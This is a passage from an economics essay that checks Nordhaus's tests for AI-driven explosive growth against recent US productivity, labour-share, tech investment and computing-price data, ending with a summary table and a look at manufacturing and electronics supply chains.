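Newer official figures are stronger. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, output per hour in US business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But one quarter means little, and the bureau's first estimate was 3.6%, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a month earlier. The revision also raised growth over the whole year from 2.1%, the figure in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%.

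Averages over several years are more informative. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. That is a clear improvement since Nordhaus wrote, but it is close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a slow period but has not yet risen well above its long-run average.

Labour's share of business income fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If the remaining 47.3% grew by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate Nordhaus used for the whole economy, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, so his date of around 2100 would hardly change.

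Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the recovery in productivity. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics pointed out in February that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was making a large contribution (Fortune, 2026). The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* is more sceptical, noting that people used generative AI in only 5.7% of work hours by mid-2025.

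Even that small share could have a noticeable effect. If people produced a quarter more in those hours, output per hour would be 1.4% higher. Spread over the two and a half years since the release of ChatGPT, that gain would add roughly half a percentage point to annual growth. This effect can't explain the improvement before 2023.

### What could come from a building boom alone

Investment has changed more than anything else since Nordhaus wrote. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly twice the 2025 figure. The paper's model matches the planned investment only if a boom makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The spending is evidence of what firms expect, and they risk bankruptcy if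 the profits don't come.

A boom in data centres automatically raises information capital's share of all capital. It can also raise electricity use and, through extra borrowing, interest rates. All of this can happen even if AI has not made the rest of the economy more productive. The information-processing share of equipment fell after the previous technology boom ended, and has since returned only to its level of the early 2000s.

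The effect on productivity is smaller. By 2026 the five firms' yearly spending would be about $600 billion above its 2022 level, or around 2% of US output. Computing equipment lasts only about five years, so it might have to earn 30% of its cost each year to be worth buying. If it earned that much and were all in the United States, each year's extra investment would raise output by about 0.6%. This could account for much of the recent improvement in productivity growth, but most of the spending came too late to explain the years just after 2019.

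Capital's share of income can also rise without further automation. The share includes depreciation, so it rises when firms shift from long-lived buildings to chips and software that soon need replacing, even if owners earn no more after those costs. High profits at companies that sell scarce chips also raise the share, but those profits may disappear when competitors expand.

Prices help to separate a temporary boom from a lasting change. A rise in computing's share of spending reveals little about ε if it happens because chips are scarce and expensive. But if the share rises while the price falls, buyers are increasing the quantity by more than enough to offset the lower price, as they would if ε were above 1. Between 2000 and 2015, computers' share of capital fell as they became cheaper, and Nordhaus's figures imply an elasticity of only 0.6 for them.

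Since 2022 the pattern seems to have reversed. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months, or grown about 35-fold in three years. The five firms' total spending rose only about 2.5-fold between 2022 and 2025. Even if the part spent on AI rose tenfold, firms got about 3.5 times as much computing per dollar. They spent more on computing even as it got cheaper. Substitution would produce this pattern, but so would a race to build capacity ahead of demand, so it is weak evidence of substitution unless it outlasts the boom.

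The table brings the changes together. The productivity figures are for output per hour, while Nordhaus used total factor productivity.

| Nordhaus's test | His verdict | Change since he wrote | Could a building boom explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε above 1 | Ambiguous | Most newer estimates are below 1 | No |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Up from 1.5% to 2.3% a year, about the long-run average | Partly |
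| Larger capital share | Positive | Labour's share at a record low | Partly |
| More capital relative to output | Negative | Dropped by the Stanford lab as ambiguous | A boom would raise the ratio |
| More information capital | Positive | Equipment share back to early-2000s levels, software and research still rising | Largely |
| Faster productivity growth outside information technology | Negative | No broad acceleration | No change to explain |

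The last test has become more important because a building boom alone should not make the industries that use computers much more efficient. Filippo Bontadini, Carol Corrado and co-authors find that software producers, which make up only about 6% of the US economy outside farming, contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity growth after 2017. In manufacturing, however, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019.

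In the models that lead to explosive growth, machines must produce more machines with less and less human help. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab measures this by following each dollar spent on electronics through the supply chain to see how it is divided between the owners of capital and workers. Capital's share would reach 100% if electronics factories and all their suppliers could run without people. In July 2026 that share was flat or falling slightly.
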